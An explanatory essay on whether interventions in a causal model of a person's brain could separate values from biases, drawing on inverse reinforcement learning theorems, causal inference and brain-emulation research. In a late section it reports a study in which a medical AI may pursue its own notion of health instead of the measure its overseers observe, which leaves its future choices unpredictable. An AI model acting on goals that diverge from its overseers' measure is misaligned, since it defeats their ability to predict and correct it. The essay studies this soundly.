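# Whether Interventions on a Person's Decision Process Can Reveal Their Values

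## Why behaviour alone does not separate values from biases, and what a causal model adds

Economists, psychologists and computer scientists often try to infer what people value from what they choose. This is difficult because people also make mistakes, and a mistake can lead to the same choice as a preference. Suppose an employee has thirty seconds to choose between taking a bonus in cash and paying it into her pension, and she takes the cash. She may care more about this year than about her old age. Or she may care a good deal about her old age, but the short deadline made her choose impulsively. Her choice fits both explanations, and her other choices might too.

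Suppose that scientists had a causal model of her brain, good enough to compute what she would have chosen with better information, with an hour instead of thirty seconds, or in a calmer mood. If the simulated employee picks the pension whenever she has an hour, this shows that choosing the cash was a slip only if the choice made in an hour counts for more than the choice made in thirty seconds. Someone still has to explain why it does, and the explanation may itself be a judgement about how people ought to choose. We therefore need to find out how far simulated interventions narrow the range of possible explanations, and whether deciding which simulated conditions are "ideal" brings back the value judgement that the simulation was meant to avoid.

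### Policies, planners and reward functions

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) give the most exact statement of the difficulty, using a few definitions, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Their paper belongs to inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that tries to recover an agent's goals from its behaviour.

A *policy*, written π, is the complete map from every situation a person could face to what the person would do there. The description of a situation can include everything that has happened so far, so someone who chooses differently after a bad night still has a single policy. A *reward function*, R, assigns a number to each action in each situation and stands for what the person values. A *planner*, p, is whatever turns a reward function into a policy. The person's intelligence belongs to the planner, and so do forgetfulness,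 false beliefs, impatience and every other bias. A *decomposition* of a policy is a planner and a reward function that together produce it:

p(R) = π

The two explanations of the employee's choice decompose it differently into a reward function and a planner. One pairs a reward function that favours present spending with a competent planner. The other pairs a reward function that favours the pension with a planner that makes mistakes under short deadlines.

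Most practical methods fix the planner in advance. They assume either that people always choose the best option or that they make random errors, so that better options are more likely to be chosen but never certain. Armstrong and Mindermann object that human error is systematic. People plan only a few steps ahead and weigh the near future inconsistently, and a method that models errors as random will classify a repeated error as a preference. Even if the assumption about the planner is correct, different reward functions can still produce identical behaviour, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains. A good fit is also only weak evidence that the assumption is correct. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), any policy that gives every action some chance of being chosen is noisily optimal for some reward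 function, which need not be the agent's own.

### Every reward function fits

If the observer assumes nothing about the planner, observing the policy excludes no reward function. By Theorem 1 of Armstrong and Mindermann, for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. So even after observing the employee's policy, the observer cannot tell whether she values her pension, cash or the colour of the form.

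To reject a planner that ignores values, an observer needs some view about what planners people have, and the policy does not contain one. This is true even though nobody would think a real person plans that way.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem also applies to an observer who knows the employee's policy perfectly, and so can already predict what she would do in every situation, including those that will never arise. Watching the same agent in more environments reduces some other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning, but not this one, because the observer already knows how she would act in all of them. Her policy already covers the situations in which she has an hour to decide or a better leaflet about pensions. On these definitions, then, the ambiguity remains even when the observer has much of the information one would hope to get from a simulated brain.

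Armstrong and Mindermann call three of the surviving decompositions degenerate because they are so simple and implausible. Suppose, for example, that the employee takes the cash when she has thirty seconds and chooses the pension when she has an hour, and that she never faces any other situation. All five decompositions below produce exactly that policy.

| Reward function | Planner | What it implies about her |
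|---|---|---|
| 1 for the pension, 0 for cash | Picks the higher reward given an hour; takes cash given thirty seconds | She wants the pension, and haste leads her astray |
| 0 for everything | *Indifferent*: outputs her actual policy whatever the rewards | She wants nothing |
| 1 for whatever she does, 0 for the alternative | *Greedy*: picks the highest immediate reward | She wants exactly what she does and never errs |
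| −1 for whatever she does, 0 for the alternative | *Anti-greedy*: picks the lowest immediate reward | She dislikes everything she does |
| −1 for the pension, 0 for cash | Picks the lower reward given an hour; takes cash given thirty seconds | She wants to avoid the pension, and thinking leads her astray |

The anti-greedy row reverses both the planner and the reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner, −p, as the planner that does with R what p would do with −R, so the two reversals cancel: (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. The same construction works on any decomposition. Applied to the sensible one at the top of the table, it gives the bottom row, which describes a person whose considered choices are her mistakes. This is more plausible than it looks, since people do sometimes say they overthought a decision.

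A machine that picked the wrong row and acted on it could do a lot of damage. The measure here is regret, the value that a policy loses compared with the best policy for the same reward function. For any policy π that a machine might follow,

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R).

Whatever the machine does, some reward function that the human's behaviour cannot rule out makes its conduct at least half as bad as the worst possible. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved this bound in 2017 for machines that receive a corrupted reward signal. One NeurIPS referee for *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) thought that extending it to human preferences took little work, and advised the authors to emphasise what they added about simplicity.

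### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simple explanations does not rule out the degenerate decompositions. Scientists regularly use this preference to choose among a similar excess of explanations. For example, infinitely many curves pass through any set of points on a graph, and people choose a simple one.

They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given object. No decomposition can be much shorter than the policy itself, because one further instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function", turns the decomposition into the policy. Each degenerate decomposition needs only the policy and a few more lines. The indifferent planner needs "output this policy regardless", along with a reward of zero. The greedy planner needs "pick the maximum", along with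 a reward of 1 for any action that matches the policy. The anti-greedy version adds two minus signs. All three are therefore within a small constant of the shortest possible decomposition. Adding two minus signs to any sensible decomposition also produces one of nearly the same length that fits the same policy but has the opposite reward, so choosing the simplest decomposition cannot establish whether a person wants something or wants its opposite.

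Armstrong and Mindermann then conjecture, without proof, that the sensible decomposition is much longer than the degenerate ones, so a preference for simplicity would count against it. Part of their case is that a sensible decomposition has to record how strong each bias is, in which situations and for whom. For instance, it has to record why someone who bids more for chocolates after seeing a high number is less easily swayed when bidding for wine. They add that human judgements about irrationality depend on many contingent details. In a 1984 study, American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In experiments from 1974, people disagreed about which answer to a famous puzzle about gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A decomposition that matches human judgement therefore carries information about whoever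 made the judgement, which the policy does not contain.

A short online post, *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, summarises this as the claim that a person's biases and preferences together contain more information than the person's full policy. One commenter doubted this because behaviour contains so much detail, much of it irrelevant to what anybody wants. The reply was that "people are fully rational and always do what they want" accounts for all of that detail and is shorter than any account that mentions biases. The reply seems right, because every decomposition has to reproduce the whole policy, including the irrelevant detail, so the detail adds to the length of every candidate alike.

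The argument relies on program length, which depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible decomposition has a one-symbol name. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict themselves to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as "pick the maximum" are short, but "reasonable" has no agreed definition. The NeurIPS referee objected that the submitted draft simply assumed the sensible decomposition to be complex even for someone who knows the policy, though the authors' explanation persuaded the referee to raise the paper's score. These doubts apply mostly to the conjecture. The mirror image does not depend on the conjecture, and it is enough to show that we cannot identify what a person wants by simplicity alone.

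As a repair, Armstrong and Mindermann also tried counting a program's running time as well as its length. The indifferent planner remains just as simple by this measure, and so do the greedy ones if the planner may read the reward function's code. They also tried requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. This excludes all three degenerate cases but allows hybrids, such as a person who is indifferent in half of all situations and greedy in the rest.

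Separating values from biases therefore requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call a *normative assumption*, a premise about what counts as a value or a bias that observation alone does not supply. An example is "haste makes people choose against their own values". They compare the result to David Hume's point that no set of facts about what is the case entails a conclusion about what ought to be. Yet people attribute values and mistakes to one another every day and agree much of the time. Since the theorem applies to human observers as well as to machines, people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann are fairly hopeful, because a few modest premises, stronger than assuming only that the truth is simple but weaker than assuming that people are nearly rational, might be enough to infer values from the data.

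### What a causal model adds

An obvious reply is that the observer has been looking in the wrong place, because the planner is presumably in the person's head and a policy describes only the resulting behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann raise the possibility that a person's decision procedure could reveal their values, using the example of a poker player called Alice. She holds a full house, which only one unlikely hand could beat. Her opponent, Bob, has been betting as if he can't lose, and she calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to enjoy a big win, and have concluded from his manner that he holds the unlikely hand. In this game the two reward functions are exact opposites, and the procedures also differ. One estimates Alice's chances of winning from the cards and calls if they are above one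 half, while the other estimates them from Bob's behaviour and calls if they are below one half. Someone who could inspect the procedure might be able to tell which motive Alice had, as long as they could also tell which part of the procedure was an estimate and what it estimated.

A causal model is a way to write down such a procedure. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines it as having background variables, whose values come from outside the model, and internal variables, each with an equation that produces it from other variables. It also has a probability distribution over the background variables. For the employee, the background variables might be her upbringing and how she slept, and the internal variables might be the deadline, her level of stress, how much thought she gives to old age, and her choice. An *intervention*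 replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves every other equation unchanged. So a modeller can set her stress to "low" and leave the deadline at thirty seconds, even if she has never been calm under a thirty-second deadline.

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who did most to develop this framework, sorts causal questions into three levels in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018): association, intervention and counterfactuals. Association concerns what one observation indicates about another, such as whether people who take longer over the decision save more. Intervention concerns what would happen if someone changed a variable, such as whether people would save more if the employer gave them all an hour. A *counterfactual* concerns one person on one occasion, given what actually happened, such as whether an employee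 who had thirty seconds and took the cash would have chosen the pension if she had had an hour.

An action can be associated with a good outcome and still make that outcome less likely. Bareinboim and colleagues construct a model of a drug in which 74 percent of the patients who take it survive, against 32 percent of those who do not. But if doctors gave it to everyone, 25 percent would survive, and if they gave it to no one, 40 percent would. In the model, the drug helps people with a natural resistance to the disease and harms the rest, and doctors prescribe it mainly for a symptom that only resistant patients have. Any association between deadlines and pension saving could be misleading too. Perhaps careful people both take their time and save, in which case making a careless person wait would not lead them to save more.

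The difference between interventions and counterfactuals is harder to see, and it matters more for learning a particular person's values. Imagine 100 people who must each decide whether to save some money. If all of them decide under time pressure, 50 save, and if none of them does, 50 still save. The following three populations fit these results.

| | Save either way | Save only under pressure | Save only without pressure | Never save |
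|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody switches | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Some switch | 30 | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| Everybody switches | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

An experimenter who randomly assigned people to the two conditions would correctly find that time pressure has no effect on average, but the pressure might still change every person's choice. Any even number of switchers from 0 to 100 is consistent with the results, and a larger sample would not narrow that range. Suppose Ben was under pressure and did not save. With more time, he would still not have saved if nobody switches, but he would have if everybody does.

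Bareinboim and colleagues give the same example formally, with a treatment X, recovery Y, and a hidden coin flip U. In one model Y = U, so the treatment affects no one. In the other, Y = U for treated patients and Y = 1 − U for untreated ones, so the treatment affects everyone. In both models, half the patients recover with the treatment and half recover without it. But for a treated patient who died, the probability that he would have survived without the treatment is 0 in the first model and 1 in the second. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) describes the levels in terms that also apply to the table above. An experiment reveals marginal information, which here is how many people save in each condition. The number who save in *both* conditions is joint information, and Ben's own place in the table is individual information.

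Bareinboim and colleagues prove the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, which states that answers at one level of the causal hierarchy almost never determine the answers at the level above. "Almost never" means that a causal model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. Exceptions do exist, though human decisions are seldom regular enough to provide them. For example, if every treated patient in a trial recovers and no untreated patient does, we can infer what would have happened to each patient otherwise.

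An experimenter could test Ben twice, but by the second test he would be a week older and remember the first, so the comparison would depend on assuming that nothing relevant about him had changed. Pearl makes the corresponding point about drugs, that nobody can treat a patient and then rerun the same patient untreated. A complete causal model makes the equivalent possible in three steps, which *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) lists as abduction, action and prediction. Abduction uses what happened to work out the background conditions, which here are Ben's state on that day, given that he was hurried and did not save. Action makes the change, here by removing the time pressure. Prediction runs the equations forward again from the same background conditions. A simulated brain would be useful because researchers could restart it from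 the same moment as often as they liked.

Suppose the simulation shows that everybody's choice changes when they are hurried, so that fifty of the 100 people save *only* when hurried. Anyone who trusts unhurried choices will conclude that those fifty do not really want to save, while anyone who trusts gut reactions will conclude that they do. The model gives both choices for every person with complete accuracy, but it has no variable for which choice reflects the person's values.

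The theorem about decompositions already allows for this, because a policy in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense covers both hurried and unhurried situations. An observer who knows Ben's policy knows whether he switches, yet every reward function still fits him. Experiments on groups do not reveal the full individual policy that the theorem assumes. A causal model of Ben would, and it would also show how he reacts to changes in variables inside the decision. Two people with identical policies may react differently when someone holds the deadline fixed and reduces the stress, just as the two versions of Alice would react differently to a change in whatever registers Bob's manner. A policy does not include these reactions. Whether they rule out any reward functions depends on what one assumes the change left unaffected.

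### How far off such a model is

The thought experiment requires a model of one particular person that starts from that person's state at the moment of choice. The model must have the right internal causes as well as the right outputs, and it must stay accurate under conditions that the real person never meets. Some proposals assume such a model is available, including June Ku's MetaEthical.AI, a formal scheme for computing a person's values from a causal model of their brain.

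Nobody has such a model of a human being. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish a simulation, which matches a system's outputs, from an emulation, which matches them through the same internal causes. A language model trained on someone's diary is a simulation. It can imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it will probably make one up. Intervening on a decision process requires an emulation. As of the 2025 report, nobody had recorded more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once with single-neuron resolution. Researchers had complete wiring diagrams of adult fruit-fly brains, but their largest human sample was about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 percent of the brain, and they had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Wiring alone does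 not determine how neurons behave, and passive recordings often do not determine a model's parameters, so Zanichelli and colleagues call for experiments that disturb neurons directly. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that emulating a human brain is a few decades away. The large projects of 2026 model the brain in much less detail. 张 (2026), in *覆盖十六个国家十八岁至百岁参与者，近七千个“数字孪生脑”成功构建*, a report in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes 6,986 personal "digital twin" brains, each with 90 regions, which an international team tuned to match scans of people at rest. The team has not yet tested whether the twins predict how a person changes after an intervention. Stanford University also plans a digital twin, using about 14,000 hours of imaging from roughly 100 people over five years, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build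 digital twin of human* (2026). Neuroscientists disagree about whether models that predict brain activity will also explain it, as The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports.

A model trained only on behaviour can predict people's choices well and still fail to reproduce how they respond when conditions change. The best-known attempt to predict choices directly is Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues published in 2025. It is a version of the language model Llama 3.1 70B, trained further on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology tasks, by the count of Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*. It predicted people's choices better than the specialised model for each task. According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), Binz and colleagues also take this match to indicate some alignment with the mechanisms of human cognition.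 Pirolli rejects that and sees in Centaur "a unified model of behavior sans cognition". In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) tested Centaur by letting it make whole sequences of choices on its own, instead of predicting a person's next choice from that person's earlier ones. In one task, participants choose between two slot machines and have either one free choice or six, and they explore more when they have six. Centaur predicted individual choices in this task about as well as a specialised model did, but when it ran alone it did not explore more with six choices. In another task, the better machine becomes the worse one halfway through, and some runs of Centaur never switched. Namazova and colleagues illustrate how this can happen with a crude model that only repeats the last choice. It predicts most human choices correctly, because people mostly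 repeat themselves, but it fails when conditions change. Centaur missed the effect of having more choices even though the task was part of its training, and for changes that no experimenter has made, such as turning down one signal in the brain, there are no data to learn from. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) proves a more general limit. Behaviour only partly identifies an agent's internal model of the world, so an observer may be able to narrow down what the agent would do under new conditions only to a set of possible actions.

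## Changing the situation: which explanations of a choice survive

The easiest things to change in a simulated choice are its inputs, meaning what the person sees, hears and can choose from. A researcher could give the employee a clearer leaflet about pensions, describe the cash as "money taken out of your old age", or double the bonus. Experimenters can make similar changes to a real person's situation without drugs or surgery, so it would be convenient if such changes were enough to reveal her values.

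However, her complete policy already contains the result of every such experiment, so every reward function fits all the results together. Armstrong and Mindermann state that the policy includes situations in which someone manipulates or coerces her.

An observer who has only records of past behaviour can still learn something from experiments. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) describes two worlds that produce exactly the same records, although the person would prefer a different action in each. Any method that uses only these records will be wrong at least half the time in one of the two worlds, however long the records are. An intervention can distinguish such worlds, but only if the person would react to it differently in each. Two explanations that share a complete policy predict the same reaction to every intervention.

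In his essay *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Armstrong describes an agent that repeatedly presses either button 0 or button 1, and switches between them whenever an outsider presses a button marked X. If the agent values pressing button 0, the first press of X overrides its wishes, as coercive brain surgery might. If it values pressing button 1, that press frees it, perhaps from tiresome social obligations. If it values pressing whichever button it is currently pressing, X changes its values. All three explanations predict the same presses. One commenter objected that the agent has no more values than a retractable pen. Armstrong replied that random considerations sway many human values in a similar way, especially unexamined ones, and that people are unsure whether those considerations are relevant. The objection does count against this agent as a model of a person, but the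 theorem also applies to complicated agents.

### A bidder with six explanations

In another of Armstrong's examples, which is closer to ordinary life, a man bids for chocolate in a second-price auction. The highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so the man's best strategy is to bid what the chocolate is worth to him. He values his favourite kind at €40 and the other kind at €30. Before he bids, the auctioneer mentions a random number, either 60, which raises his bid by €10, or 0, which lowers it by €10. Psychologists call this effect *anchoring*. The auctioneer also describes milk chocolate as "sweet" and dark chocolate as "sour". The man bids as follows.

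| Number announced | "Sweet" (milk) | "Sour" (dark) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | €50 | €40 |
| 0 | €30 | €20 |

The obvious explanation is that he prefers milk chocolate and is biased by the number. But perhaps the word "sweet" has pleasant associations that add €10 to his bid, while "sour" takes €10 off. Then a man who prefers dark chocolate, valuing it at €40 and milk at €30, would start from 30 + 10 = €40 for milk and 40 − 10 = €30 for dark, just like a man who prefers milk and ignores the words.

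Each effect could also be something he values. He might get €10 worth of satisfaction from naming a price close to a number he has just heard. He might enjoy chocolate more when someone has called it sweet, much as a placebo can help a patient who knows it is a placebo. This gives six pairs of planner and reward function that all produce the bids above.

| Favourite | Effect of the number | Effect of the words |
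|---|---|---|
| Milk | Bias | None |
| Milk | Something he values | None |
| Dark | Bias | Bias |
| Dark | Something he values | Bias |
| Dark | Bias | Something he values |
| Dark | Something he values | Something he values |

Identifying the right row takes log₂ 6 (about 2.6) bits of information, and the bids provide none of it. One bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question.

### Changing what the bidder hears

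Armstrong mentions possible experiments on the bidder but does not calculate how a neutral description or a silent auctioneer would affect the bids. The results below follow from his numbers. Suppose the auctioneer says "milk" and "dark" instead of "sweet" and "sour", and that these plainer words don't affect the bids. Each cell gives the bid for milk chocolate, then the bid for dark.

| What the auctioneer does | If he prefers milk (two explanations) | If he prefers dark (four explanations) |
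|---|---|---|
| Says "sweet" or "sour", announces 60 | €50, €40 | €50, €40 |
| Says "sweet" or "sour", announces no number | €40, €30 | €40, €30 |
| Says "milk" or "dark", announces 60 | €50, €40 | €40, €50 |
| Says "milk" or "dark", announces no number | €40, €30 | €30, €40 |

The neutral description rules out some of the six explanations. If the man still bids more for milk chocolate, two remain, and if he now bids more for dark, four remain. Leaving out the number rules out none, because under all six the number moves his bid by €10 and the effect disappears without it. The experiments measure how much each input contributes to the bid, but not whether that contribution is a bias or something he values.

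This matters to anyone who wants to act on his behalf. Suppose he bids more for dark chocolate under the neutral description, and a friend wants to buy him a bar. The shop sells only milk chocolate labelled "sweet" and dark chocolate labelled "sour". If the words mislead him, the friend should buy the dark bar, which is worth €40 to him, while the milk bar is worth €30. If he really enjoys chocolate more when it is labelled "sweet", the values are reversed and the friend should buy the milk bar. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* contrasts this with physics. A theory that invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts would be silly but harmless, since physicists could use it to make all the same predictions. Two explanations of the bidder can also make all the same predictions, but which bar the friend should buy depends on which explanation is true.

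Most people would nevertheless call the effect of the number a bias. In *Three anchorings*, Armstrong compares three details of a sale that change what people will pay. The buyer may first think about the last two digits of their social security number, the seller may be rude, or the chocolate may taste disgusting. Armstrong observes that almost everyone considers the effect of the digits a bias. He expects almost everyone to consider the effect of taste a preference, and people to disagree about rudeness. In *Normative assumptions*, he adds a version in which the experimenters will broadcast the insults or compliments, and the participant's decision, to the world, and he calls the same reaction perfectly rational there. In *anchoring vs taste a model*, the buyer names a price after watching a film scene that shows either a wheel stopping at £0.01 or £100, or someone biting into a chocolate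 bar that turns out to have nuts or not. With either scene, the buyer offers £1 or £3 depending on the outcome shown, but people call the effect of the wheel a bias and the effect of the nuts a taste. Since the prices are identical, people must be relying on a view about which details *should* affect what someone pays.

### Experiments that the bidder takes part in

A better experiment might let the bidder choose his own inputs. Armstrong considers letting him pick the number that the auctioneer announces. A man who enjoys echoing numbers might ask for 0, to enjoy naming a low price. A man who knows that numbers bias him would pick the amount he was going to bid anyway, and a man who is unaware of the bias might pick at random. This experiment would separate bias from value for the number. The auctioneer could test the words in a similar way by charging for the description. A man who enjoys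 hearing his chocolate called "sweet" should be willing to pay up to €10 for that description, while a man who knows that the word only misleads him should pay nothing. Together with the neutral description, these experiments could reduce the six explanations to one.

Making the choice real is another change of input, and it has been tested on actual people. *Anchors on prices of consumer goods only hold when decisions are hypothetical* reports that announced prices affect what people say they would pay, but not what they do when the decision is real. This makes the chocolate bidder less realistic. It also counts against the idea that people get €10 worth of pleasure from echoing a number, since they could get that pleasure in a real purchase too. But they may still enjoy it slightly, enough to do it when no money is at stake.

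Armstrong argues that such experiments fail in general because nobody has to stop at six explanations. Suppose the bidder picks 40, the amount he was going to bid. Anyone who wants to describe him as fully rational can add another term to his reward function, such as satisfaction from stating his true valuation when asked for a number. The new reward function fits all the results so far, and they can add a further term after the next experiment. According to Armstrong, this looks contrived only because we already assume that people want money, are reasonably good at getting it, and either notice anchoring or think the number irrelevant. The experiment with the paid description has the same weakness, since it treats what the man pays for the word as a better guide to his values than what he bids for the chocolate, even though the word could mislead him both times.

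So Armstrong is right about an unlimited list of explanations, but experiments can narrow a limited one. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, considered only agents who might have false beliefs and might give in to temptations they had planned to resist. In one of their examples, someone eats at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. A method that ignores temptation infers that this person prefers doughnuts, while the paper's method gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café. In another example, a walker takes the long way round to the café. She may be avoiding the doughnut shop, or she may be heading for a noodle shop that she doesn't know is closed. If someone told her that the noodle shop was closed and she still went the long way round, the observer could rule out the false belief as an explanation.

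Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, give a more exact account of when experiments help. They model a user who repeatedly chooses among options with unknown odds of success, like a gambler choosing among slot machines, while an observer sees the choices but not the winnings. The user makes a random guess at each machine's odds, based on current beliefs, and plays the one with the highest guess. One kind of biased user misreads a fixed share of the results. If μ is a machine's true chance of winning, u is the chance that the user sees a win as a win, and v is the chance that the user sees a loss as a win, then the machine appears to win with probability

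ν = uμ + v(1 − μ).

A user who misses one win in three on a machine that wins 60 percent of the time behaves exactly like an accurate user whose machine wins 40 percent of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that no number of observed choices can distinguish these two users. In their tests, no classifier did better than chance.

The next case is a user with confirmation bias, who becomes more likely to misread a loss as a win as they grow more confident in a machine. The observer makes the machine lose every time. An accurate user soon gives up on it, but the biased user keeps playing. In simulations, the observer needed 16 rounds to reach the target for telling the two users apart when it also dictated which machine to play, and 27 when the user chose freely. The observer learns nothing from the same experiment about a user who misses some wins but never misreads a loss, because that user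 sees the forced losses correctly. So even with a short list of explanations, an experiment must create a situation in which they predict different choices.

Biechy and colleagues say that their guarantees hold "relative to the assumed model class", and that people might also be acting out of habit, attitudes to risk or changing goals. A gambler who is fond of one machine might keep playing it through 16 losses while interpreting every loss correctly. The assumed model class doesn't include this gambler, so the test would report a confirmation bias.

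### The theorem for any set of conditions

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem extends to any set of conditions, including ones that only a simulation could create. Let c stand for a condition, such as a particular leaflet, wording or deadline, and let π_c be the policy that the person follows in that condition. If the planner may depend on the condition, then for every reward function R there are planners p_c such that

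p_c(R) = π_c for every condition c.

As with the original theorem, the proof lets each p_c output π_c regardless of which reward function it receives. The result also follows if we write the condition into the description of each situation, because this combines the separate policies into one large policy, to which the original theorem applies. Therefore, even if a researcher simulated the employee under a million different leaflets, every reward function would still fit.

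R is the same in every condition here. Even if we knew that none of the leaflets had changed what the employee values, that alone would not rule out any reward function. We would also need to know something about how the leaflets affect her planner.

Armstrong and Mindermann work through a case with two conditions. In the normal condition, the person acts rationally on their reward function. In the other, someone has used propaganda, drugs or brain surgery to override the person's choices, and the person now acts to maximise a different reward function. If we consider only two planners and two reward functions, there are four possible explanations.

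| | Reward function stays the same | Reward function changes with the condition |
|---|---|---|
| **Rational in both conditions** | Excluded, because it predicts no change in behaviour | Fits: the person is rationally pursuing new values |
| **Rational only in the normal condition** | Fits: the person now acts against their values | Fits: the person has lost control of their choices, which by coincidence serve their new values |

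Seeing both conditions excludes one explanation of the four. The remaining three disagree about whether the override harmed the person.

To avoid this problem by ignoring every condition in which the person is being manipulated, an observer would have to identify those conditions without already knowing the person's reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann's definition, which separates a manipulative advertisement from an informative one, does not make this possible. Under their definition, an action overrides a person's reward function if it puts them in a situation where their policy does badly by that function, so an observer must already know the function to apply the definition.

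### How far behaviour limits predictions about new situations

An observer rarely knows a person's complete policy, and usually has to predict what the person would do in a new situation from what they did in old ones. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt calculate how much an observer can predict about an AI agent this way. They assume that the agent chooses whatever it expects to produce the most utility, that it correctly understands the effects of its decisions in the setting where it was observed, and that the observer can measure the utility.

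In Bellot, Richens and Everitt's main example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B. It has learned their effects on patients whose blood pressure varied naturally. Doctors now consider using it for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. Two models of the world fit all the existing data equally well. In one, A works for 80 percent of the new patients and B for 20 percent. In the other, A works for 40 percent and B for 80 percent. The AI might have learned either model, so the observer cannot predict which treatment it will choose.

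The data still narrow the range of possible values for the advantage that the AI sees in treatment A over treatment B, from between −1 and 1 to between −0.4 and 0.8. Because this range includes zero, the observer can't rule out either treatment. Watching the AI in more settings can narrow the range further. But if the AI learns that something about the patients' blood pressure has changed, but not what, the range goes back to −1 to 1.

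Bellot, Richens and Everitt also relax their assumptions. If the AI's beliefs are slightly wrong, the range widens to between −0.55 and 0.88 in one calculation. They then suppose that the AI pursues its own idea of health instead of the measure that the observer sees. If at least 90 percent of patients who are healthy by the observer's measure are also healthy by the AI's, the range is −0.64 to 0.82. If the observer assumes no connection between the two measures, the range is −1 to 1 again, and the observer can learn nothing from the AI's past behaviour about what it will do next.

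*World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that when an agent is not competent at some set of goals, an observer can construct a false model of the world in which the same behaviour looks competent. An observer who assumes too much competence may therefore mistake a failure to plan for an unusual belief about the world.

Someone who already knew that the employee wanted the highest possible lifetime income and understood her current pension scheme could use these results to work out limits on what she might do under a new scheme. Someone still trying to find out what she wanted could not use them, because the results give no limits without a measure of her utility, or of something known to be related to it.

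## Intervening inside the decision process: wiring and labels

The employee's policy already covers what she does when given a new leaflet or deadline, but not what she would do if a variable inside her decision were changed. Suppose the thirty-second deadline raises her stress and she takes the cash. At least two wirings would produce this behaviour.

| How the deadline works | Thirty seconds | An hour | Thirty seconds, stress held low |
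|---|---|---|---|
| It raises her stress, and stress makes her take the cash | Cash | Pension | Pension |
| It raises her stress, but she takes the cash because she only has time to read the first option | Cash | Pension | Cash |

The wirings differ only in the last column.

Armstrong and Mindermann's proof allows any planner that outputs the right policy. With a causal model, we can also require a decomposition to state which parts of the brain store the reward function and which act as the planner. Researchers could then change the part that supposedly stores the reward function and check whether the person's choice changes as the decomposition predicts. This requirement excludes planners that match nothing in the mechanism, such as one in which stress affects the choice when it actually has no effect. Under the same requirement, two people who would behave identically in every situation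 could have different values. Armstrong accepts this in *Three anchorings*, although it conflicts with the idea that two algorithms are equivalent whenever they give the same outputs for the same inputs.

Still, the mirror-image decomposition, which reverses both the planner and the reward function, fits the wiring as well as it fits the behaviour. Suppose one group of neurons holds a number for each option, 3 for the pension and 1 for the cash, and another group picks the option with the higher number. The numbers may record how much she wants each option, which is the obvious reading, or how much she dislikes it, in which case the second group picks whatever she dislikes most. Both readings predict the same result for every intervention. For example, both predict that she will take the cash if someone raises its number to 5.

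### Three levels of access

Armstrong's *Learning human preferences* separates an agent's wiring from its interpretation, using terms from system identification, the branch of engineering that builds models from data. *Black-box* knowledge of an agent is knowledge of its policy. *White-box* knowledge is knowledge of the algorithm that produces the policy, including its modules and the connections between them. *Structured white-box* knowledge adds labels for what each module does, such as "beliefs", "preferences" and "action selector". Armstrong thinks that people have a mixture of black-box and structured white-box access to one another. For example, people who see a speaker freeze on stage use their understanding of other minds to infer that the speaker is probably afraid.

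Running an agent in every environment can reveal its whole policy, and following its internal workings can reveal its algorithm. Moving up a level, such as from policy to algorithm, requires further assumptions. Many algorithms produce the same behaviour, but Armstrong thinks a preference for simplicity is very effective for choosing among them. Researchers with a causal model of a brain would not need to choose, because they would already have the algorithm.

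The labels are harder to determine than the wiring. In Armstrong's diagram, observations feed into the "beliefs" and "preferences" modules, which both feed into the "action selector". If we erased the labels, we could write anything in the boxes, including "Tuna", one of Armstrong's examples. Requiring the labels to fit the diagram excludes "Tuna", but "beliefs" and "preferences" have matching positions, so we could still swap them. We could also redraw the boundaries, shrinking "beliefs" and "preferences" until they only pass information along and letting the "action selector" cover the rest of the brain. The diagram would still fit, and the description would be shorter because it would not have to specify where each module ends. This is the indifferent planner again. If "preferences" expands to cover nearly everything instead, we get the greedy or the anti-greedy planner. A preference for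 simplicity therefore favours bad labels, just as it favoured degenerate decompositions.

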